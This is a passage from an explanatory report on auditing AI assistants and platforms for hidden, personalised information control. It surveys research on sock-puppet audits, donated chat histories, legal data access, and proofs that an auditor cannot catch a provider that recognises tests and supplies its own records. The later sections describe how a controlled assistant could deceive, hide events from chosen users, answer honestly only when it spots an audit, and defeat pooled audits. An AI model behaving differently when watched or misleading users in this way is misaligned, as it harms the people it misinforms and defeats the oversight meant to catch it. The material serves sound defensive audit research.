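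Le Merrer and colleagues therefore had good grounds to reject a random bug as the explanation. They could not rule out other bugs, because a faulty spam filter might hit a whole circle of friends who share the same links. A filter that correctly identified a network of fake accounts would also produce a cluster, as would a deliberate campaign against a political group. To distinguish these causes, someone would have to look at what the restricted users posted or at Twitter's own records.

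The study also shows why individuals struggle to interpret their own experience. A restricted user in the worst-affected neighbourhood would have met many others with the same complaint and might have concluded that Twitter was restricting everybody, while most other users would have met hardly any and might have dismissed the complaints. Both impressions were wrong, but showing this required the wider sample.

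### Accounts run by AI on X

When a system shows real users different things, the users' own behavior could always be the cause. If 55-year-olds see different posts from 25-year-olds on X, X may be reacting to their age, or the two groups may be clicking on different things. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* by having an AI model do the clicking.

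They wrote descriptions of 14 imaginary Americans, called personas, with ages, home towns, education levels and political views drawn from census and survey data. They opened 80 accounts on X for each persona, 1,120 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post that X showed an account and decided, as that persona would, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

The 80 accounts of a persona had the same instructions but not the same profile on X. The researchers randomly chose 20 to keep the persona's own details and changed one detail for each of the other three groups of 20. They changed the age through the birth date, the gender through the display name and the location through the internet address. Because the instructions were the same, an account listed as 55 would react to a given post just as a matching account listed as 25 did. Any lasting difference between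 their feeds therefore had to start with X's response to the birth date.

X's "Following" feed, which lists the latest posts from accounts the user follows, also served as a baseline. The researchers compared it with the "For You" feed, where an algorithm picks the posts, on six measures, including how many posts were toxic, polarising, left-leaning or right-leaning. Each account browsed both feeds for 24 days, starting at the presidential election of November 2024, and together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views. If 20 percent of the posts in an account's For You feed leaned right, compared with 15 percent in its Following feed, the algorithm had added 5 percentage points.

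Across all accounts, the share of right-leaning posts was 23 percent higher in For You than in Following, while the share of left-leaning posts was not significantly different. The profile details seemed to matter very little. Testing three details against six measures gave 18 average effects, of which two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Accounts with an older profile saw slightly more toxic posts, and accounts in more urban places saw slightly fewer polarising ones. Neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

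The results changed when the researchers looked at each persona separately. Of the 14 × 18 = 252 effects, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For each of the six measures, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. For left-leaning posts, none of the three average effects was significant, but seven effects on individual personas were. The same profile change could raise the share of such posts for one persona and lower it for another.

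Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Each of the 252 comparisons compared only 20 accounts with 20 others, and perhaps half of the 26 significant effects are false positives, with no way to tell which. The joint tests are good evidence that X responded to profile details differently for different kinds of user, but they don't reliably show how it treated any one kind. All the accounts were also new, so X had little other information about them and may have relied on their profiles more than it would for established users.

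### Effects that cancel out

A simple example shows how an average can hide a large effect. Suppose researchers draw lots to give half of their accounts an address near the factory. Half of the accounts in each group belong to campaigners and half to people who avoid politics. Away from the factory, the assistant leaves the gathering out of 20 percent of its answers to both kinds of user. Near the factory, it leaves it out of 25 percent of its answers to campaigners and 15 percent of its answers to the others. The average effect of the address is:

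(5 + (−5)) / 2 = 0 percentage points

An audit that looked only at the average would miss effects that cancel out, even with a million accounts, because a bigger sample only reduces noise. A controller could cause this on purpose by hiding a gathering from people who might attend and mentioning it more often to people who would stay at home or disapprove.

An effect on a small group can also barely change the average. If the assistant always hid the gathering from 1 percent of the town's residents and treated everyone else normally, the town's overall omission rate would rise from 20 percent to 20.8 percent.

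Auditors can avoid both problems by examining each kind of user separately, but this takes far more data. Suppose they want to distinguish an omission rate of 5 percent in one group from 10 percent in another. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference. The number of answers they need from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

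The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the desired chance of detecting a real difference. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance in the two groups. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small difference requires very large samples.

Auditors who do not know what the controller is hiding have to test many subjects. With 100 subjects and a 5 percent risk on each, they should expect about five false alarms even if the assistant is honest. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which raises the number of answers needed for each one:

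| What the auditors test | Answers needed per group, per test | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 subject | 430 | 860 |
| 100 subjects | 1,030 | 206,000 |
| 100 subjects for each of 14 kinds of user | 1,360 | 3.8 million |

The answers on each subject should also come from different accounts, because 430 answers to one person are mostly evidence of what the system tells that person. The repeated readings of TikTok view counts have the same limitation.

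These numbers apply to a controller that nudges people. A controller that hides a subject completely is much easier to catch, because a few omissions in a row are strong evidence of hiding if people elsewhere usually hear about the subject. The controller can lower its risk of being caught by hiding the subject only some of the time, but then more people will learn about it.

### Assistants that remember

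The program that compared maps could check every version because there were only 250, but an assistant has no fixed list of answers to check. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) contrasts older personalised systems, which select from a fixed set of items, with AI systems that compose something new in response to a user's history. The answers can also keep changing with that history, so a test from last month may not describe what the nurse would get today.

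Most tests of language models leave this history out, including the comparisons between developers and countries. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much difference it might make. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 users of Google's Gemini to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They also put the prompts to the same models repeatedly through the interfaces for software developers, where the models had no memory of any user.

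The repeated prompts showed how much answers varied by chance, and the real users' answers varied much more. When asked to recommend companies, for example, the models without memory named Tesla 93 percent of the time, while real users' assistants named it 35 percent of the time. Memory probably explains only part of this difference. The consumer apps also have hidden instructions that the developer interfaces lack. And each person asked each question only once, so the study could not measure how much one user's answers varied by chance.

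Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate real users. They gave the models conversations chosen at random from a public collection, conversations chosen for their relevance to the question, or a short description of an imaginary user. On the recommendation questions, only the descriptions produced as much variety as real users got, and often more. This makes sock puppets look promising, but they could match the variety of answers a town's residents get without reproducing the answers any particular resident gets.

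*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such tests. Every simulated user should send the same request word for word, and only the clues about who is asking should vary, such as a name or a stated personal fact. If the clue is the user's writing style, the wording has to change, but the request must keep its meaning. Researchers should decide in advance what they will measure, so that they cannot pick out whichever difference happens to look large. One suggested measure is a checklist of the facts that a good answer should contain, which researchers would have to draw up from an independent reference.

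Abeliuk and colleagues also warn that a single-question test catches only the first appearance of a clue, whereas an assistant's memory accumulates clues over many conversations. A sock puppet account that researchers opened last week has no years of small remarks about the factory, sore knees and a niece in the police. Researchers could write and enter such a history in an afternoon, but the timestamps would look suspiciously close together. A controller could learn to recognise such accounts and give them honest answers.

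### Donated conversations

Some real users are willing to share their histories. In a data donation, people ask a company for its records about them and pass the file to researchers. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to obtain a copy of these records.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. The histories included 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users for later use. It had written 96 percent of them without the user asking. The researchers judged that 84 percent of all the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said.

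The study was about privacy, but files like these would also help detect control. They show what an assistant told a real person and what it had noted about that person by then. If 1,000 people in the town donated their histories, researchers could check which users who asked about the explosion were told about the gathering. They might find that the assistant left out the gathering mostly when its notes described the user as a critic of the factory.

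This would be a lead but not yet proof, because critics may also have asked different questions. Researchers could follow it up by giving sock puppets the same notes and changing one note at a time, as Hagar did with a stored preference for a publisher. Donations would supply realistic histories for the experiment, which would isolate the cause.

Volunteers who donate their data may differ from people who refuse, and people who trust their assistant completely have little reason to take part. The company also produces the file that volunteers donate, so a controller could remove a revealing note from it or replace an old answer with a more complete one. Donors could photograph some answers as they arrive and compare them with the file, but they would have no way to check for missing notes.

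The privacy risk is high. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 percent of the notes, and information about the user's feelings, beliefs or other mental states in 52 percent. ChatGPT had saved something about the health of 35 percent of the participants. Removing names would not make such a file anonymous, because people in the town could identify a retired nurse who lives beside the paint factory and has a niece in the police.

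Researchers also need help reading so much material. Dash and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the notes, and its labels matched human ones about 74 percent of the time. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines health information in ChatGPT histories, uses a version of Meta's Llama for similar work. Researchers can run Llama on their own computers, so donated histories don't have to be sent to another company.

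Under an information control regime, an archive of donations would be dangerous as well as intimate, since it would list people who had asked about a protest. Those with the most to fear would be the least likely to donate, although the answers they received might be the ones the controller had altered. Cha warns of a related imbalance in systems that learn from individual users what harms them, where people in minority groups may have to explain more and give up more privacy to get the same protection.

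### Asking the assistant about itself

Asking the assistant whether it tailors its answers would be much easier. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested something related, models' ability to identify details they had made up about a user. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged that between 35 and 49 percent of the claims about these people had no proper basis in the three facts.

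Each model then reviewed its own claims. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B labeled 13 percent of its claims unsupported, while the judge found that 48.7 percent were. Models that labeled the fewest claims unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, with a rank correlation of −0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. This pattern is uncertain because, with only 12 models, the margin of error just included zero.

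The models did better at comparing their own claims with each other. Given an unsupported claim and a supported one, they rated the unsupported one as more doubtful between 58 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It can therefore be worthwhile to ask an assistant which of its statements about you are guesses, but it is a mistake to choose an assistant because it reports few guesses.

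Nobody had told these models to hide anything, but a controller could train its assistant to deny that it tailors the news, so a denial would be very weak evidence. An admission would be worth following up, as it was when Grok displayed its instructions, although an assistant can also invent an explanation for its own behaviour.

The nurse might learn more by changing what the assistant knows about her. ChatGPT lets users read and delete the notes it saves about them. If her assistant did the same, she could ask about the explosion several times, delete the note that gives her address, and ask several more times. If the gathering appeared in the answers only after she deleted the note, she would have good evidence that the note affected them. If nothing changed, she would have learned little, because a controller could keep a second set of notes that users cannot see.

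### What the law can obtain

Companies hold records that could settle many of these questions, but asking for them does not always work. After their WeChat experiment, the Citizen Lab researchers asked Tencent, which owns WeChat, for the data it held about them. Tencent's replies did not disclose that it inspected files, as the experiment had shown it did.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger claim. Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, including those to elections and fundamental rights. The requirement applies to services that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to these services as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in the conference report *Making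 Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, explains that ChatGPT can search the web and that the law has no category for AI services.

Researchers are still finding out what data they can get. *AKOS* (Hunsky, 2026) announced that Slovenia's regulator would brief researchers on 2 December about their options. The Act does not define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies use this gap to offer ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated figures.

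Aggregated figures are poorly suited to detecting control that is tailored to each person. In the example of the campaigners and the people who avoid politics, a table of omission rates by address would show 20 percent everywhere. To find the effect, researchers would need individual answers and the assistant's notes about each user, which are the records that privacy law protects most carefully.

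The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has tried to reconcile the two laws in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms that offer a feed not based on profiling should not push users towards the personalised one, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the non-personalised feed is on. Each user then has a baseline to compare with their personalised feed, as the accounts on X did with the Following feed.

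The EDPB also encourages platforms to collect less personal data, which has mixed effects on detection. A controller that knows less about people is less able to tailor what it tells them. But if a company deletes its notes after a week, researchers who arrive a month later cannot work out why the nurse got the answer she did.

All of this assumes that the regulator and the company are separate. If the state controlled the system, it would also control both the office that approved researchers and the office that supplied the logs. Researchers would then have only sock puppet accounts, photographs of answers and whatever data volunteers dared to donate.

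## Mathematical limits on auditing a system that may recognise the auditor

An auditor can't establish that a company is honest, however many questions they ask, if the company supplies both the answers being tested and the records used to check them. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this for audits of discrimination. They also show that a second source of information can solve the problem, even if that source contains errors.

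### The audit as a game

The game has two players, a platform and an auditor. The platform runs a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. The auditor sends it applications and sees the decisions, but not how the system reached them. In the main example, the platform passes if the acceptance rate for women is at least 80 percent of the rate for men. The platform knows this rule, and it knows which applications come from the auditor because they arrive through a channel it built for the audit.

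The auditor has to find out whether the decisions they received were fair and whether ordinary applicants would have received the same ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the decisions they receive can't detect any manipulation that makes those decisions meet the fairness threshold.

Suppose one platform treats everyone fairly, while another discriminates against ordinary applicants but sends the auditor the same decisions as the fair one. Any rule that clears the first platform also clears the second, because the auditor's records are identical. Asking ten times as many questions doesn't help, since the longer records would be identical too. A test could be certain to fail the second platform only if it failed every possible set of decisions, and then it would fail the fair platform as well.

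The same argument applies to a controlled assistant. Suppose an inspector asks 1,000 questions about industrial accidents and requires at least 80 percent of the answers to mention any planned public meetings. A pass shows that the answers the inspector received met the standard, but not what the assistant told a nurse who lives near a paint factory.

The proof assumes a platform that makes no mistakes. A real one might contradict itself or fail to recognise some of the auditor's questions, and then a single source could be enough to reveal the control. Grok's users, for example, learned about its hidden instruction from Grok itself. So the proof shows that detection can't be guaranteed, but an auditor may still succeed by luck.

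The paper also gives a formula for how many decisions a platform can alter before a single-source auditor can no longer detect the changes. With the 80 percent threshold, the formula as printed produces a negative number, so it is not useful in practice, but the impossibility proof does not depend on it.

### A second source that makes mistakes

The remedy is to check the platform's answers against an independent source, such as satellite images or ordinary users' screens. The auditor uses this source to predict what an honest platform would answer. The source's accuracy, p, is the share of these predictions that would be right if the platform were honest. The inconsistency count is the number of predictions that differ from the platform's answers.

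Suppose an auditor asks the assistant 100 yes-or-no questions about recent events in the town, such as whether the police closed a road, and compares the answers with what residents saw. Residents make mistakes, so they would agree with an honest assistant only 94 percent of the time. If the controller has altered a share γ of the answers, the expected number of mismatches in N cross-checks is:

N × [γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)]

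With an honest assistant, γ is zero and the auditor should expect 100 × 0.06 = 6 mismatches. Now suppose the controller has altered a tenth of the answers. The residents' accounts expose 94 percent of the altered answers and wrongly conflict with 6 percent of the others:

100 × (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 14.8

The auditor should therefore expect about 15 mismatches. Both numbers will vary by chance, so the auditor needs a cut-off. If they raise the alarm at 11 or more mismatches, they will wrongly accuse an honest assistant about 4 percent of the time and catch the altered one about 89 percent of the time.

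The result depends heavily on the second source's accuracy. The table uses the same formula for 100 cross-checks, with cut-offs that keep false alarms below 5 percent:

| Accuracy of the second source | Mismatches if honest | Mismatches if a tenth of answers are altered | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | over 99% |
| 94% | 6 | 14.8 | 89% |
| 70% | 30 | 34 | about 17% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | about 4% |

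The alteration adds N × γ × (2p − 1) mismatches on average. When the source's accuracy, p, is 50 percent, this is zero, and more cross-checks can't help because the source is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. More cross-checks do help when the source is 94 percent accurate, but detecting small alterations takes a lot of them. If the controller changed only 1 answer in 100, the auditor would need roughly 4,700 cross-checks for an 80 percent chance of noticing.

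Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on American census records. Their system predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and gave positive results to women only 24 percent as often as to men. The version the auditor saw changed enough of the women's results to pass the audit. The second source contained first names but not gender, so the auditor guessed gender from the names, with 94.2 percent accuracy. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time. Using more queries for cross-checks raised the detection rate but left fewer for measuring the discrimination itself.

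### Who measures the errors

The auditor has to know how often the second source is wrong, and this figure must not come from the platform. Suppose the platform claims that residents agree with an honest assistant only 85 percent of the time. The auditor would then expect 15 mismatches per 100 answers, so the 15 found when a tenth of the answers have been altered would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies on the platform's figure is again unable to detect the manipulation, even with extra cross-checks. They recommend estimating the second source's accuracy from outside material such as censuses, surveys or journalists' investigations.

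Overestimating the residents' accuracy can also make an honest assistant look dishonest. If the residents were right 90 percent of the time instead of 94, an honest assistant would produce 11 or more mismatches in about 42 percent of audits. An auditor could measure the residents' accuracy on subjects that the controller probably doesn't care about, such as bus timetables, but residents may be much less reliable about a fire than about when a bus left.

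Even then, a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found large discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official channel and what its public site showed. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Meta once gave academics data that turned out to have errors. Either discrepancy could have come from manipulation or bad engineering.

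### Looking for something rare

The cross-checks above assume that the controller alters a substantial share of answers. It may interfere much less often. Suppose an assistant behaves badly in a share p of conversations (here p is no longer a source's accuracy), and an auditor tests it with independent random questions, or probes. The chance that n probes all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs:

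(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 probes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 probes, the auditor has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

Medical researchers use the same rule in reverse. If a side effect appears in none of 30,000 patients, they can be 95 percent confident its true rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of an auditor's 30,000 probes came from accounts in the nurse's town, and none found deception, the assistant could still be misleading users in up to 1 percent of conversations there.

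The figure of 30,000 probes also assumes that the assistant treats a probe as it would treat a real user. If it answers honestly whenever it recognises a test, only the unrecognised probes count. If it recognises 99 percent of them, the auditor would need 3 million. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough, and the auditor again has the two identical records.

Someone also has to recognise the bad answers. Checking 30,000 answers against an independent reference, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. If three of them were bad, a checker who wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest answers would raise about 300 false alarms alongside the three real cases.

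A good guess about where to look can greatly shorten the search. If the assistant hides the families' gathering in half of its answers to people near the factory, five probes from that neighbourhood are enough. But to know to ask about the gathering, the auditor must already have heard of it from another source.

Without such a guess, careful choice of questions may not help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no decisions. The platform had to stand by the decisions it had already given the auditor, but it could change all the others later. They calculated how far the gap between two groups' acceptance rates could still vary after the audit:

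remaining range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a range of 2 means the auditor has learned nothing. Testing a tenth of each group leaves a range of 1.8. In the formula, the range depends only on the shares tested, not on which cases the auditor chose, so no strategy can do better than picking at random. A language model can be asked a practically unlimited number of questions, so the share tested is close to zero and the range stays close to 2.

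This is a worst case, because it does not restrict how the system might treat untested cases. In experiments with simpler models, Godinot and colleagues found that the least flexible ones were much easier to audit on the larger datasets. When a model has to follow a simple rule, an auditor can learn something about that rule from every answer.

### Faster ways to find rare behaviour

Several groups have tried to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful response. The highest probability they observed grew predictably as they tried more questions, so they could forecast what would happen with up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tried.

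*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. Suppose 10 percent of prompts produce a mildly excessive response, 10 percent of those produce a worse one, and the same fraction applies at two further stages. The final behaviour occurs in 0.1⁴ of cases, or 1 in 10,000, but each stage involves an event common enough to measure. The paper's estimates needed as few as 200 queries.

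The experiments measured overlong or repetitive responses, problems that vary by degree. An AI that hides an event may give no such gradual warning, because an answer that mentions the event doesn't reveal that the answer to a slightly different question would have omitted it. The prompts also came from a mathematical procedure rather than real users, so the reported probabilities don't predict how often people will encounter the behaviour.

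An operator can use real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took past conversations, with identities removed, and had a new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations. For one model, they fixed their predictions before looking at usage data. These conversations look like ordinary requests to the model, so the method largely solves the problem of systems recognising tests. But the operator holds the conversations, and in an information control regime the operator works for the controller.

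### Hiding the questions

An audit can mislead if the company can see what the auditors search for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation which found that Meta had monitored the names and keywords Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, and had removed the advertisements those searches would find. As a result, the regulators' search results improved more than the platform as a whole did.

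Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the provider can't tell which answers the auditor will read. The two sides first agree on a long list of questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers so it can't change them later. The auditor then collects the answers to a random selection using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the provider. The auditor doesn't learn the answers to the remaining questions.

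In an ordinary audit with 400 questions divided equally between two groups, the provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering two answers. If the auditor keeps its selection of questions secret, the provider has to alter answers across the whole list to be confident of passing. The provider is then more likely to alter the answer to a check question, for which the auditor already knows the correct answer from elsewhere.

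On a dataset of American criminal defendants, with race as the protected characteristic, 20 check questions detected manipulation 37 percent of the time in an ordinary audit and 60 percent of the time in a hidden one. With 50 check questions, the figures were 68 and 90 percent. Hiding the audit helped much less on a set of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8 percent of the data. With 50 check questions, it raised the detection rate only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent. An audit would be similarly weak against a controller that misleads only one neighbourhood.

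The improvement also depends on how cautious the provider is. Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider wants a high chance of passing and so leaves a wide safety margin. A provider willing to risk failing would make fewer alterations, so hiding the questions would help less.

The auditor still needs a second source for the check questions. If assistants treat each user differently, the auditor would also have to pair every question with a realistic user history.

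### What the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied this kind of prior knowledge in 2025. In their setup, an auditor collects cases with known right answers, then checks whether the platform's answers are plausible as well as fair. The researchers prove that this check gives no protection if the platform knows which cases the auditor holds, because it can then choose answers that pass both tests. A public dataset is therefore a poor source of cases.

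A private set can help, but how much depends on how often honest models make errors on the task. In one experiment, models classified whether people in photographs were smiling. Good models usually give the same answer on this task, so suspicious answers stood out, and with enough cases the platform could hide almost no unfairness. In the other experiments, such as predicting whether someone had a job, even honest models made many errors, so some unfairness remained undetectable with as many as 5,000 cases.

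This suggests that an auditor should test a controlled assistant on facts that honest sources seldom dispute. For example, asking how many workers came onto the ward that night is a better test than asking whether the owners neglected safety. The auditor would also have to keep the list of facts from the controller, and so could not ask the controlled assistant to help compile it.

Cryptography can establish other facts without prior knowledge. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small fraction of a model's responses for proof that the provider ran the computation it promised. This can catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and it slows the service by less than 1 percent. A similar proof could show that the nurse and her neighbour received answers from the same agreed system. The provider would have to cooperate, and the proof wouldn't show that the agreed system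 was truthful.

According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), auditors with the developer's training code and data can detect direct edits to a finished model, which auditors who can only question the model can't. But the code and data don't reveal a slant introduced when the developer chose among several trained models. To check that choice, auditors would also need a selection plan that the developer had registered in advance.

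### Pooling checks with people who may be dishonest

One person seldom has enough cases for any of these tests, so it makes sense for people to combine their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if some of these auditors secretly work for the provider. Each auditor questions a language model and shares only totals, such as how many comments about each religious group the model called toxic. The others can't verify the totals because they can't see the underlying questions.

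In simulations, one dishonest auditor working alongside 20 honest ones made a mildly biased model appear fair in every run. A standard defence is to discard reports that differ too much from the rest, but this works badly when honest auditors study different populations, because their results do differ. It would work even worse under personalised control. If the assistant hid the gathering only from people near the factory, their reports would be the unusual ones, and the group would discard its best evidence.

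Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor's new report with that auditor's earlier ones. An auditor who keeps drawing questions from the same collection should get fairly steady results, while one who adjusts their totals to cancel out everyone else's will not. Reports that don't fit an auditor's history count for less. In tests with three biased models and between 1 and 19 dishonest auditors, this method let a biased model pass in 3 percent of runs, down from 97 percent. The mildly biased model was still the hardest to catch, and passed in 20 percent of runs when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest.

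The method protects less well against an auditor whose false totals never change. It also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, that everyone in the group has a verified identity, and that the provider can't distinguish the group's questions from ordinary ones. In an information control regime, the last two assumptions conflict. A list of verified members would keep out impostors, but a controller that obtained the list would know whose questions to answer honestly.

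### Open, porous and closed borders

Where the border is open, an auditor can check the assistant hundreds of times against foreign newspapers, rival models and people abroad, and can estimate how accurate those sources are without the controller's help. The impossibility result hardly matters there, because few auditors would rely on a single source. The main difficulty is finding rare or local interference, which outside sources may not cover.

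A border that lets only some information through reduces the number of cross-checks people can make. Suppose a person can check only 20 of the assistant's answers, using a source that is 94 percent accurate. They should expect 1.2 mismatches if the assistant is honest and about 3 if the controller has altered a tenth of its answers. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, they would have to wait for four mismatches before concluding that the assistant had been altered, and they would catch an altered assistant only about a third of the time. Fifty people with 20 different checks each could easily tell whether it had been altered, but they would have to trust each other and have a way to exchange results that the controller couldn't alter.

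When the border is closed, the impossibility result applies to everything that residents can't observe for themselves. Testing the assistant can't establish whether its account of a foreign war is true. Residents can still check its claims about their own town against what they see. They can also compare an official audit with the answers on their own phones. That might reveal that the controller treats auditors differently, but it can't expose a lie that the controller tells both auditors and residents.

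### Where fairness audits are a poor model

The last point reflects a difference between discrimination and information control. A fairness audit examines how the platform treats its users, so the second source only has to provide an accurate record of the platform's decisions. To detect false or missing news, the auditor also needs a record of what happened in the world.

Some tests come closer to this problem because they compare what people see rather than whom a system accepts. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) gives a general procedure for testing whether a platform's choice of content follows a stated rule. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the idea to pairs of users who should receive similar content. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), the auditor compares a filtered feed with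 a baseline feed, and the platform fails if the two differ by more than chance would explain. These tests could detect a controller that slants one person's news, as long as the controller doesn't also supply the baseline.

They still need a number to compare. A fairness audit gets one easily because each decision is a yes or a no, but an assistant writes free text, so the auditor has to decide what to count. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) warns that a platform can improve its score without reducing the harm the score is supposed to measure. It proposes grouping items that do equal harm and giving every item the worst score in its group. An auditor might put refusals, deflections and omissions in one group, since all three leave the nurse without news of the gathering. The paper tested its proposal only on synthetic data, and people often disagree about which answers are evasive.

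The two-source test also assumes that mismatches are independent. This is roughly true of errors in guessing gender from names, but errors in news are clustered. Suppose the auditor asks ten questions about each of ten events, and the second source has a 6 percent chance of being wrong about each event, in which case it is wrong on all ten questions. An honest assistant would still average 6 mismatches, but the chance of 11 or more would rise from about 4 percent to 12 percent. Asking one question about each of 100 events would be safer, though a small town may not have that many.

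Fairness auditors can usually rely on an independent regulator to make the platform answer many questions or take part in a cryptographic protocol. A state-run regime would have no such regulator. Fairness auditors can also take their time, because a hiring system that discriminates this month will probably do so next month. The assistant needs to hide the gathering only until Thursday, and checking 30,000 probes takes longer than that.
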